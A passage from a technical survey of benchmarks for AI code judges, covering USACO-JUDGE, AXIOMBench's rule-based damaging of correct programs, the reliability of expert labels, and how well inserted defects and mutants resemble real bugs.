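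A judge's accuracy on single pairs also overstates how well it can choose from a larger set. Jiang and colleagues took five solutions to each problem and counted a judge as right only if it preferred a correct solution over every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 82% of cases when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions but only 42% when judging its own.

### Using submissions by people

Programming contests produce large numbers of faulty programs with verdicts attached. Zhao and colleagues report about 270 million submissions on Codeforces for 9,800 problems, or roughly 27,000 per problem. Nobody has to pay for a model to generate these programs, and the mistakes are ones people made while trying to solve the problems.

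UOJ-Bench, one such benchmark, takes its programs from the Universal Online Judge, a contest site. Deng and colleagues used two of its sets. In one, standard tests exposed the faults in all 479 programs. In the other, 1,046 programs passed the standard tests, but other users later found inputs that made them fail. The second set is a good source of subtle faults, but neither set contains a correct program, so a judge that rejects every program gets every verdict right.

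To fill this gap, Deng and colleagues built USACO-JUDGE from 39 problems in the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. It has 900 programs written by five human competitors and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A third of the programs are correct.

Deng and colleagues set quotas by score. Each of the 21 harder problems has ten correct programs and 20 faulty ones, four in each of five bands from 1–19 to 80–99 points out of 100. If we count the correct programs as a sixth class, S is 0.95 for these problems. The 18 easier problems have half as many programs each. Programs in the top band were scarce for these problems, so Deng and colleagues filled only 21 of its 36 places and gave the other 15 to the band below. No band includes programs that score 0.

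They also tried to keep the faults varied. They removed programs that differed from another only in details such as names, comments or spacing, then measured how much the rest differed in wording, structure, features such as loops and data structures, and running times on the tests. Starting with one program for each problem and band, they repeatedly added the program least like those already chosen, penalizing programs whose author was already represented.

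A judge that rejected every program in USACO-JUDGE would be 67% accurate. GPT-5.5 got 94% of verdicts right on the easier problems and 91% on the harder ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 got 95% and 82%. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 68% of the correct programs, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5. This tendency to reject correct programs can't be measured on a benchmark that has none.

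Deng and colleagues also required judges to support a rejection with a counterexample, a valid input that makes the program fail. On the harder UOJ-Bench set, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model, rejected 88% of the faulty programs without tools but found counterexamples for only 11%. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% and found counterexamples for 77%. This requirement also guards against the author shortcut, because a judge can reject a program for its style but can't use style alone to produce a working counterexample.

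Checking the submissions takes work, though the submissions themselves may be free. The contest organisers had published the tests and reference solutions but not the programs needed to check new inputs, so experienced competitors had to write one for each of the 39 problems. Six of the problems allow several right answers, so they also needed custom programs to check the output.

Contest verdicts also don't measure readability or maintainability. Older submissions may appear in a judge's training data, but using problems from 2026 reduces that risk. Mixing human and model authors can bring back the author shortcut, because the quotas cover problems and scores but not each author's share of correct and faulty programs. The penalty for repeated authors makes this less of a problem but doesn't eliminate it.

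### Asking for a program of a stated quality

The most direct method is to tell the generator how good the program should be. Kim and colleagues did this in 2023 for text in general, requesting equal numbers of answers at each of five scores to train their judge model, Prometheus, an earlier version of the Prometheus-14B in the table above. How balanced the answers are depends on how well the generator matched the requested scores.

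Research on simulated students offers the closest evidence for code because it also requires capable models to make mistakes on request. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a model trained to be broadly capable to behave as if it had only partial knowledge.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) tested how often 13 models follow such a request. The test had 60 questions about what a short Python program does, two for each of 30 known misconceptions. Each model had to answer as a student with the stated misconception would. In one question, a program checks whether a list has any elements and whether its first element is 1. Python skips the second check if the list is empty, but a student who thinks Python always makes both checks would expect an error. The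 table shows eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Gave the requested wrong answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 86.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-coder, 30B | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 14B | 55.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 7B | 53.4% | 33.3% |

In its written reasoning, Qwen3-coder began by assuming the misconception, then switched to solving the question. Yeltekin attributes this to coding models being trained on large amounts of correct code. The results for the two 30B models fit that explanation, and those for the 14B models fit it weakly. At 7B, however, the coding model followed the request more often than the general one.

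Even moderate non-compliance with requests for lower-scoring programs would recreate the skew. Suppose benchmark makers request equal numbers of programs at scores 1 to 5, and 55% of the requests for a lower score produce a 5 instead, close to Qwen3-coder's rate of correct answers. Then 64% of the programs score 5, and 9% fall at each lower score. If the makers treat the requested scores as true scores, 44% of the labels are wrong. At Claude Opus 5's rate, only about 3% would be wrong. But choosing a wrong answer from a list may be easier than writing a whole program of a requested quality.

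In *KASER*, Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026) gave models a student's earlier work, or a description of the student based on it, and had them predict the student's next program. To compare the errors in the predicted and real programs, they divided the number of errors that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, so a perfect match scores 1. On Java exercises, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.02 and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.05 to 0.08. Duan and colleagues concluded that the models lean toward correct code even when the student's record is weak.

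Training the smaller model on real student programs raised its score to 0.115, and a further stage that rewarded it for matching the students' errors raised it to 0.157. Even then, it reproduced only about 20% of the students' logic errors, although nearly all the errors it included were ones the students had made. These are small models by current standards, and "behave like this student" is a vaguer request than "include an off-by-one error". Another language model identified the errors, and its labels matched human labels only moderately well.

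Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, made a more precise request, asking five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for Java programs that compile but contain exactly one logic error of a kind a student might make. They don't report how often the programs contained exactly one such error. They compared 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 real student programs and found that the model's errors were less varied. Faulty conditions and boundary mistakes made up 68% of the model's errors and 37% of the students'. A residual category, which included wrong overall approaches and programs with several faults, accounted for 28% of the student programs and 7% of the model's.

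Two experts who didn't know the source of each program took 84% of the model's programs for student work and rated its errors as more plausible than those in real student programs. Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the experts recognised real student programs as student work, so the 84% doesn't show that the experts couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The rating scale favoured errors that showed a single recognisable misconception, so the model's errors probably scored higher because they were cleaner. Clean errors are a disadvantage in a benchmark for code judges if they are easier to spot than the tangled faults in real code.

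A model can also write code that is worse than intended. *LLM-itation is the Sincerest Form of Data* (2024) compared incorrect solutions that GPT-4o wrote on request with incorrect solutions by students. On one exercise, the students' programs passed 17.3% of the tests on average, while GPT-4o's failed every test. Giving GPT-4o the tests and the rates at which students failed them didn't always help. *Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Denny and Rogalska, 2024) got better results by telling models which errors are common and how often they occur. Without that guidance, the models produced many errors that students were unlikely to make.

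The problem persists with newer models. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how often they solve problems and what errors they make. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (November 2026) still describes a tension between a model being trained to be accurate and having to imitate someone with limited knowledge.

None of these studies asked for whole programs at every point on a quality scale and then checked the scores, so it remains unknown how often current models produce the quality requested. Benchmark makers can still use such requests if they score the results independently. If a prompt raises the share of lowest-scoring programs from 2% to 20%, they can collect 90 of them by generating about 450 programs instead of 4,500, even though the model ignores most of the requests. For closer control, benchmark makers can give the model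 a good program and a specific rule for damaging it.

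## Balancing the scores by damaging good programs in controlled steps

AXIOM, the method behind AXIOMBench, starts with programs that are ready to ship. Language models then damage them according to fixed rules, each of which limits how good the resulting program can be. Every program therefore has a target score before anyone reads it.

### The scale and the rules

Wang and colleagues score programs from 0 to 5, based on whether the program works and whether fixing what remains would take a small local change or a restructuring. AXIOM has 45 perturbation rules, each an instruction to change an existing program in one specified way. Each rule has a score ceiling, the highest score a program can have after a model applies the rule.

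| Score | Does the program work? | Work still needed | Rules with this ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | None | 5 |
| 4 | Yes | A local change to improve code quality | 10 |
| 3 | Yes | Restructuring to improve code quality | 9 |
| 2 | No | A local change to make it work | 11 |
| 1 | No | Restructuring to make it work | 10 |
| 0 | No | Not worth repairing | None |

A function that sorts a list might score 4 if it had an unhelpful variable name, or 3 if it repeated the same block of code in five places. A loop that stops one item too early would make it a 2, and an algorithm that can't handle repeated values would make it a 1.

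The scale gives more weight to whether a program works than to how long it would take to fix. The program with the broken loop scores lower than the one with repeated blocks, even though fixing the loop takes a minute and tidying up the blocks may take an hour. The scores are also ranks, with no fixed amount of work between one and the next, so Wang and colleagues avoid Pearson's correlation.

The five rules with a ceiling of 5 change a program without making it worse, for example by rewriting it in a functional style or solving the task with a different algorithm. The other 40 rules make the program worse.

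If a model applies several rules to a program p, the score of the resulting program p′ is

s(p′) = min(s(p), c₁, c₂, …, c_n)

where s(p) is the starting score and c₁ to c_n are the ceilings of the rules. The lowest number wins, whatever the order of the rules. An average would let harmless changes hide a bug. If a model applied one rule with a ceiling of 5 and another with a ceiling of 2, the average of the ceilings would be 3.5, which would place a broken program among the working ones.

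Lowering a 5-point program to a target score requires at least one rule whose ceiling equals the target and none whose ceiling is lower. That leaves 15 usable rules for a target of 4, 24 for a target of 3, 35 for a target of 2 and all 45 for a target of 1.

### From a good program to a damaged one

Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 tasks from each of four sources: LiveCodeBench, the hard part of BigCodeBench (Python tasks that call many library functions), the competition-level problems in APPS, and the Java, Python and C++ exercises in Aider-Polyglot. The reference programs supplied with the tasks became the first 5-point programs after passing their tests. LiveCodeBench has no reference programs, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them.

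Each task needed at least two programs that scored 5. When a task had fewer, a model rewrote an existing program using a single rule that capped its score at 5, and the researchers tested the result.

The procedure for the damaged programs is as follows:

1. Pick one of the task's 5-point programs at random, and a target score from 1 to 4.
2. Choose up to five rules whose lowest ceiling equals the target.
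3. Have a model apply the first rule, then have a model apply the next rule to the result, and so on.
4. Run the tests on the finished program, and discard it if the outcome contradicts the target.
5. Repeat until the task has at least two programs for each target score.

At each step, the software picks the model at random from DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the most expensive one can rewrite an average AXIOMBench program for less than half a cent, excluding the cost of the instructions. Wang and colleagues allow several steps because earlier work often made a single small edit, such as replacing one operator, which produced only local, similar flaws.

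Choosing the model at random also makes it harder for a judge to score a program by recognising which model wrote it, since the same four models produce the programs at every target from 1 to 4. The top score is an exception because some 5-point programs are the original reference programs, which none of the four models edited. A judge could still gain some advantage there by recognising unedited code.

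The phone-number program that one of the judges misjudged illustrates the formula. The original, written in C++, copies only the digits of the input, drops a leading 1 if there are 11 digits, and raises an error if the result isn't a valid number. The damaged version has two changes. The first stores whether the number is valid in a new variable and raises the error at the end instead of immediately, which affects neither the program's behaviour nor its quality. The second replaces the loop that picked out the digits with code that converts the whole input to an integer and back to text.

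The conversion stops at the first character that isn't a digit. An input of 2234567890 still works, but 223-456-7890 becomes 223, which the program rejects as too short. If the number starts with a bracket, as in (223) 456-7890, the conversion fails outright. Restoring the original loop fixes both problems, so the ceiling for that change is 2. The harmless change has a ceiling of 5, and min(5, 5, 2) = 2.

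### What the tests can settle

Programs with a target of 3 or 4 must pass every test, and programs with a target of 1 or 2 must fail at least one. Wang and colleagues test only the finished program, which saves a lot of checking but doesn't show whether each step followed its rule. For example, a model that rewrites a program in a new style may repair a bug that an earlier step inserted. If another bug remains, the program still fails its tests and stays in the pool.

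Breaking programs by rule comes from mutation testing, which Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace to a 1971 student paper and several publications from the late 1970s. A mutation operator makes one small change to a program, such as turning an "and" into an "or", to produce a mutant. Programmers then run their tests on the mutant. A test kills the mutant if it gives a different result than it did on the original program. The share of mutants killed shows how well the tests find faults.

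AXIOM also uses tests and altered programs, but for a different purpose. It treats the tests as reliable, uses them to screen the altered programs, and then uses those programs to examine a judge. This makes it closer to bebugging, a practice from around 1970 for measuring how many errors a programmer would find. A system inserted random errors into a program and recorded their locations, but hid the locations from the programmer.

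Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the counter is no longer less than 10, changing "less than" to "not equal to" doesn't change what the loop does. Jia and Harman leave such equivalent mutants out of the mutation score, but no program can identify all of them. In a judge benchmark, an equivalent mutant would be a working program labeled as failing.

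*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) tested code judges on 348 programs with inserted defects, but could not confirm that each defect changed the program's behaviour, because the contest's hidden tests ran only inside the official judging system. In 35 of the programs, the altered line may never run on a permitted input. If it never does, a judge that correctly reported no problem would be marked as having missed one.

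AXIOM's filter removes these cases, since it discards any program with a target of 2 that still passes every test. But it also removes programs with real faults that are too subtle for the tests to catch, where a judge would be most useful. Weak tests can also let broken programs into the benchmark as working code, if a model accidentally breaks a program with a target of 4 and no test fails. CodeJudge-Eval dropped APPS problems with few tests for this reason, and AXIOMBench draws on APPS too.

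### Programs for the wrong task

No rule has a ceiling of 0. To get 0-point programs, Wang and colleagues pair a task with a program written for a different one. They first turn each task description into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. The distance d_ij between tasks i and j is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their numbers, so it is 0 for tasks whose numbers point in the same direction and larger for unrelated ones. The chance of pairing task i with task j is

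p_ij = exp(d_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(d_ik / τ)

with τ set to 0.03 and the sum running over all the other tasks. Such a small τ strongly favours distant tasks. A task at a distance of 0.9 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.6, because exp(0.3 / 0.03) is e¹⁰.

The program can have any target score for the task it was written for, so a program that scores 0 may be flawless code that solves the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues treat the score as beyond dispute, and no person checks it.

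Every program that attempts the right task scores at least 1, however bad it is. The lowest score therefore tests whether a judge notices that a program is irrelevant, and a hopeless attempt at the right task gets the same score of 1 as a program that only needs restructuring.

### How much of the balance comes from selection

At this point, Wang and colleagues had 7,689 programs for 398 tasks. They kept at most 90 programs from each source at each target score, or 360 per score in total, and chose which to keep by how different they were from one another.

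The difference between two programs is the smallest number of tokens (words and symbols of code) to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. Comments and spacing don't count. The selection starts with a random program, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its closest match among those already chosen.

Suppose the pool has a sorting function, a copy with one of its 50 tokens changed, a date parser and a phone-number cleaner. If the sorting function is selected first, the date parser might come second, at a distance of 0.8. If the phone-number cleaner is 0.7 from the sorting function and 0.6 from the parser, its distance to the nearest selected program is 0.6, so it comes third. The altered copy is only 0.02 from the original sorting function, so it comes last.

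This filter keeps out near-copies, but it compares text, and a benchmark for judges needs a variety of faults. If two versions of the same function have unrelated one-token bugs, their text is almost identical, so the filter will probably remove one of them. It may keep both a date parser and a sorting function with the same off-by-one error, because their text is very different.

Selection also raised the average program length from 40 to 58 lines, and from 330 to 477 tokens, perhaps because the programs least like the others are often the long ones.

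The table compares the target scores of the full pool with the true scores of the finished benchmark.

| Score | Programs before selection | Share | Programs in AXIOMBench | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,158 | 15.1% | 330 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 909 | 11.8% | 316 | 16.1% |
| 2 | 1,038 | 13.5% | 335 | 17.1% |
| 3 | 942 | 12.3% | 363 | 18.5% |
| 4 | 1,045 | 13.6% | 361 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 2,597 | 33.8% | 257 | 13.1% |
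| Total | 7,689 | | 1,962 | |

Before selection, a third of the programs had the top score, and the normalised entropy (S) was 0.950. The twelve-model dataset, built just by asking models for solutions, has the same S, although its scale is different. In AXIOMBench, S is 0.997. The change is clearer in the earth mover's distance from an even spread, which fell from 0.49 points before selection to 0.06 in the finished benchmark.

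Almost all of this improvement came from the limit on programs per score. The expert who checked the programs afterwards could move them only between scores 1 and 2 or among scores 3, 4 and 5, because the tests had already shown which ones worked. Given the final counts and the limit of 360, S must have been at least 0.996 before the expert's check.

The rules still supplied enough programs at every score, including 909 with a target of 1, which the limit couldn't do. At the invented benchmark's 2% rate, collecting that many by just asking for solutions would take about 45,000 programs. The shares for targets 1 to 4 were already nearly equal before selection, though this too was partly due to quotas, since the procedure repeats until each task has two programs for every target.

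Quotas can also balance natural defects, as in Deng and colleagues' USACO-JUDGE. Damaging programs by rule has the advantage of making a large pool easy to produce and giving each program a provisional score.

### How reliable the labels are

One expert with more than ten years of programming experience set the final scores. For each program, the expert saw a comparison with the 5-point version it came from, the rules applied, the test results, the output of a static analysis tool (which checks code without running it) and a quality report by DeepSeek-V3.1. The expert then decided whether the change needed local repair or restructuring and, for working programs, whether the code had any quality flaws.

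The expert kept the target score for 1,431 programs, or 73% of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets were already highly accurate. But the 1,431 include 330 programs with a score of 0, which the expert couldn't change. Of the other 1,632 programs, the expert changed the scores of 531, or 33%.

Agreement on the remaining 67% is also less impressive than it looks, because the tests had already ruled out at least half of the possible scores. A program that fails its tests, for example, can only score 1 or 2. Choosing randomly among the scores still possible would match the target about 40% of the time. The rules clearly predict the expert's score, but if the expert was right, a benchmark that used the targets unchecked would mislabel one in three of its damaged or top-scoring programs.

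The checking took 14 hours, or 26 seconds for each of the 1,962 programs and 31 seconds for each of the 1,632 that needed a decision. A person can read a short comparison and confirm a plausible score in that time, but could hardly read the whole program, which averages 58 lines, and both reports.

The expert also knew the target score or could work it out, and working quickly makes that problem worse. According to the first version of the paper, the expert was given the target. According to the later account, the expert saw only the rules, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the target from the lowest ceiling. Some of the 1,101 targets the expert confirmed may have survived because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a proposed number seen before making an estimate.

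DeepSeek-V3.1 helped to damage the programs, wrote the quality reports for the expert, and was then one of the two models tested as judges. Wang and colleagues say the reports were only advisory. If they influenced the expert anyway, the true scores would be biased toward DeepSeek-V3.1's own assessments, and the judges built on it could appear more accurate than they are.

The two versions of the paper report agreement between raters differently. In the first, three experts with at least five years' experience scored 196 programs, a random tenth of the benchmark. All three gave the same score to 76% of them, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.964. The later version gives a kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 96.7% for two raters.

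Alpha can be 0.964 even if the experts disagreed on a quarter of the programs. If one expert was a single point away from the other two on each disputed program, alpha would be about 0.97. Most of the variation in the scores comes from whether a program passes its tests and whether it belongs to the task, which nobody had to judge. If the experts had guessed at random between 1 and 2 for failing programs and among 3, 4 and 5 for passing ones, alpha would still have been about 0.86, assuming the usual share of 0-point programs and measuring disagreement as squared differences.

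The share of exact matches is more informative here. Three raters who guessed would all agree on about 31% of the programs, so 76% is well above chance, though it shows much less agreement than the alpha suggests. The meaning of the later kappa depends on whether it is weighted. An unweighted kappa counts every mismatch equally, so 0.967 would mean that the two raters matched on about 97% of programs. Two of the original three experts would have matched on about 84%, assuming that only one expert dissented whenever the three did not all agree. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it can be as high as the alpha even with many more of them.

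It would help most to have a second expert score a sample without seeing the rules or the target. Wang and colleagues could then score the judges' existing answers against both the targets and the expert's scores, much as Farrag did with released and audited labels. If the ranking of judges stayed the same, errors in a third of the targets would matter little. The most doubtful labels are those that separate local repairs from restructuring. None of the judges could reliably make that distinction either, and errors in the labels may be part of the reason.

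### One large fault or several small ones

The formula for the target score counts only the worst change, so a program with five small bugs has the same target, 2, as a program with one. If the five bugs are in unrelated lines, five local changes may still fix them. But if a short function has the wrong starting value, loop limit and stopping condition, a developer would probably rewrite it. Quality flaws can add up in the same way. One badly named variable needs only a local fix, but five different flaws of that size in one function may call for a thorough cleanup, which would make the program a 3 instead of a 4.

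In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022) damaged ordinary sentences to train SEScore, a metric that rates machine translations and other generated text without needing human ratings to learn from. Their software inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped words up to five times per sentence. After each change, a model estimated the probability that the old version implied the new one, and the reverse. If both probabilities were at least 0.9, the error counted as minor and took 1 point off the sentence's score. Otherwise it took off 5.

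Xu and colleagues then added up the penalties. In their worked example, four errors totaled −12, so two were severe and two were minor. Five minor errors carry the same penalty as one severe error, so on AXIOM's scale a similar rule would move a program with five small bugs from 2 to 1.

They didn't compare adding up errors with taking only the worst one, but they did test whether severity matters. When every error counted as 1 point, the metric's rank correlation with human ratings of individual Chinese-to-English translations from 2020 fell only from 0.261 to 0.234, but its correlation with ratings of whole translation systems fell from 0.684 to −0.058. Counting errors without weighing their severity was therefore not enough. AXIOM considers severity but not the number of errors, and nobody has measured how much accuracy it loses as a result.

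A sum wouldn't necessarily suit code better, because faults in a program can interact, whereas readers of a translation notice each error more or less separately. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with three tests. One change replaces "equal to" with "not equal to", which sends the program down the wrong branch. The other replaces "less than" with "greater than or equal to", which reverses the answers. The program fails two tests with either change alone but only one with both, because the faults partly cancel out.

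Mutation testers have studied combinations of mutations at length. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) distinguishes two surprising outcomes. Tests sometimes catch a combination although they miss each mutation alone, and sometimes miss a combination although they catch at least one of its mutations alone.

AXIOM's filter catches interactions between changes when they affect whether the program works. If two changes that should only reduce quality break the program together, it fails a test and the filter drops it. The filter also drops a program if two bugs in it cancel completely. Complete cancellation is probably rare. Jia and Harman describe experiments on a few small programs in which tests that caught every mutant with one change also caught over 99% of those with two or three.

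However, the tests can't separate a 2 from a 1 or a 4 from a 3, and small faults would blur those distinctions as they accumulated. Only the expert, who had the rules in view and half a minute for each case, could correct such errors.

Besides accumulation, the 531 corrections may have been needed because a model misapplied a rule or a later step undid an earlier one. SEScore guards against later steps undoing earlier ones, since its software doesn't let a new error overlap an old one. AXIOM has no equivalent safeguard because its models rewrite whole programs. A rule also has the same ceiling in every program, although undoing the same change might take one line in a short function and a day's work in a long program.

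The expert had the sequence of rules for each program, so the records needed to distinguish these explanations already exist. If small faults add up, the expert should have lowered the score more often for programs with four or five damaging changes than for programs with one. If the corrections instead result from misapplied rules, they should cluster on particular rules or models, and many should raise the score.

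### Related methods

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022) argue in *SESCORE2*, a follow-up to SEScore, that having a model invent the errors passes on the model's biases and limits the errors' variety. They instead find a real sentence similar to the original, list the edits that would turn one into the other, and apply a random selection of up to five. The penalties of 1 and 5 points remain. For catastrophic errors they use unrelated sentences, much as AXIOM uses programs for the wrong task. Averaged over translation, dialogue and other text, the new metric's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.279, compared with 0.246 for SEScore.

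More recent work on code supports part of that criticism. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models without special training were generally poor at turning a correct program into a good faulty one. Its solution was to fine-tune a model on pairs of accepted and rejected contest submissions that were at least 70% similar. The model learned to write only the difference between the two programs, so it couldn't rewrite the rest. This produced 12,629 faulty programs, but they were made to test bug-fixing models and have no graded scores.

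AXIOM's models had no such training, but they had an explicit rule to follow at each step, which is easier than inventing a plausible bug. The filter also discarded their clearest failures.

Other 2026 benchmarks have more independent checks on their labels. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) starts with 456 bundles, each containing a Java method, its documentation and part of a test. The researchers put a fault of known severity into one part of a bundle before models judge it. Two annotators with experience in Java and testing independently labelled all 1,368 altered samples, including how severe each fault was. In AXIOMBench, only a tenth of the programs had more than one human scorer.

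*Judge Reliability Harness*, a set of tools for checking judges of text and of AI agents, measures whether a judge's score changes when an edit alters the meaning and stays the same when an edit doesn't. Across four judges and four benchmarks, changing only the formatting, wording or length sometimes caused errors, and no judge was reliable in every setting.

AXIOM's rules with a ceiling of 5 would allow the same check for code. Each rewritten program should get the same score as its original, so a judge that scores them differently is reacting to style. Wang and colleagues use these rewrites only to add top-scoring programs, and the selection then tends to separate a rewrite from its original when the two are too similar.

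## Whether inserted defects resemble the ones models make

An even spread of scores gives a benchmark enough bad programs, but a judge that catches inserted defects may still miss natural ones. The two kinds can differ in how they affect the running program and in how they look to someone reading the code. Wang and colleagues drafted three AXIOM rules for each score ceiling, based on common defects, had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest more, and checked by hand that each rule matched its ceiling. They did not draw the rules from a sample of real failures or compare the resulting faults with the ones models make by accident.

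### Artificial faults in software testing

Researchers who compare test suites have long used mutants in place of real bugs, which are scarce. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this practice against 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they took a test suite that missed it and added a test that exposes it. If mutants resemble the bug, the added test should also catch some mutants that the original suite missed.

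For 73% of the bugs, adding a test made the suite catch more mutants. This was partly because some of the added tests ran code that no other test had reached. The suite caught more mutants in 94% of cases when the added test reached new code, and in 59% when it didn't.

Just and colleagues then read the 95 bugs for which the added tests caught no further mutants. Better mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them. The other 63 had no obvious counterpart among mutants, and developers had to change or rewrite the algorithm to fix 37 of those. Another of the 63 was in a check for whether either of two numbers, u and v, was 0. The code tested whether u × v was 0, which goes wrong when both numbers are so small that the computer rounds their product to 0. A routine edit to the correct check is unlikely to produce this bug, which came from a sensible idea that fails in rare cases.

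Models also make this kind of mistake, as many agents did with the circle in the missile-defence experiment. One of AXIOM's rules replaces an algorithm with a plausible but wrong one, which is a larger change than a mutation operator can make. But the model applying the rule has to invent the wrong algorithm, and it may not choose one that a model would write by mistake.

Just and colleagues also found that test suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a large suite catches more of both simply because it contains more tests. In nine C and Java programs, most correlations between the two were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

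Mutants were still useful for choosing a test suite. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites that caught the most mutants with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to catch a given bug in the Java programs and 46 points more likely in the C programs.

The objection about size also applies to code judges. A harsh judge, like a large test suite, catches more inserted defects and more natural ones. It does so because it rejects more programs, working or faulty, as CodeJudge did on AXIOMBench. If judges differ mainly in harshness, those that catch more inserted defects will also catch more natural ones, even if skill with one kind doesn't carry over to the other. A fair comparison would set every judge to reject the same share of working programs, just as Papadakis and colleagues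 held the size of the suites constant.

They also measured how closely each mutant behaved like the real bug, using the Ochiai coefficient. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) gives the formula in terms of failed tests:

Ochiai = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

A is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and B the set that fail on the real bug. If the mutant fails tests 1, 2 and 3 and the bug fails tests 2, 3 and 4, the coefficient is 2/√9, or 0.67. Half of the real bugs had at least one mutant with a coefficient of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. A large pool of artificial faults may therefore contain good imitations of most real bugs, but a random sample from it will contain few of those imitations.

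In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. This evidence is thin, since only one of their eight programs contained real faults.

### Faults written by language models

Mutation operators make small mechanical edits, whereas AXIOM has language models rewrite the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of faults written by language models in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*. They started from 851 real Java bugs and had several tools insert faults into the code surrounding each one. They then ran each mutant against the tests that expose the real bug.

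The table compares two rule-based tools, PIT and Major, with two prompting methods, LLMorpheus and LLMut. The figures for the prompting methods are for DeepSeek-V3, a predecessor of one of the models that inserted defects into AXIOMBench's programs. A mutant counts as coupled if it fails at least one test that exposes the bug. A bug counts as matched if at least one of its mutants is coupled. The last column excludes mutants that pass every test, since AXIOM's filter would discard them.

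| Method | Bugs matched | Bugs with an Ochiai score above 0.8 | Mutants coupled | Coupled, among mutants that fail a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40% | 23% | 24% | 43% |
| Major | 67% | 35% | 39% | 75% |
| LLMorpheus | 69% | 26% | 52% | 69% |
| LLMut | 91% | 60% | 51% | 68% |

LLMut is far ahead in the first two columns, so it produced at least one similar mutant for most bugs. But only 11% of its mutants failed exactly the same tests as the real bug, and a quarter failed no tests. Among the mutants that failed a test, Major's were coupled to the real bug slightly more often than LLMut's. LLMut's main advantage was therefore the range of its mutants, which made a close match more likely.

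LLMut may have matched some bugs because it had memorised them. It matched 96% of the 605 bugs in Defects4J, a well-known public collection that grew out of the work by Just and colleagues, but only 79% of the 246 in ConDefects, another collection. However, Major, which can't have memorised anything, also fell on ConDefects, from 71% to 56%, so the gap may be mostly because the ConDefects bugs are harder to imitate.

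A larger limitation is that these collections consist mainly of bugs in people's code. An inserted fault that resembles a programmer's slip may not resemble a model's misunderstanding. The study of simulated student errors described earlier suggests that faults written on request are also less varied than real ones.

A fixed set of rules can also miss whole classes of fault. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that existing mutation operators could fully reproduce only 20% of the faults in several collections of deep-learning bugs. One collection consisted of mismatched array shapes, which no operator was designed to produce. Another used a framework that the mutation tool didn't support. Without these two collections, the share rose to 43%.

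Basing inserted defects on descriptions of real bugs can make them more realistic. *IBIR* (2020) presents a tool that uses bug reports to guide the faults it inserts. With 100 attempts per bug, the tool's best imitation had a similarity above 0.5 for more than half of the bugs, and the tool did much better than ordinary mutation with the same number of attempts. Many of its individual faults still had little in common with the bug they were meant to imitate. This suggests basing a judge benchmark's rules for inserting defects on a collection of models' actual failures, then checking the defects they produce.

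### Detectors trained on inserted bugs

An inserted fault can fail the same tests as a natural defect and still be much easier to notice when reading the code, which may be all a judge does. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) tested the same detectors on both inserted and real bugs. These detectors read code without running it.

One of the detectors, trained by He and colleagues, looked for variable misuse, such as calculating an area as width × width instead of width × height. The training data were correct Python functions and copies with a randomly inserted misuse. The detector was close to perfect on new examples made the same way. They then replaced the inserted bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub and kept the rest unchanged. Precision fell by only 7%, but recall, the share of bugs it caught, fell by 56%.

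They improved the detector by adding a second training stage on several hundred real bugs mixed with many more correct functions. To test whether the real bugs mattered, they also trained a version that used inserted bugs instead, with the same proportion of correct code. The table shows the results on real code for variable misuse and for wrong operators, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to".

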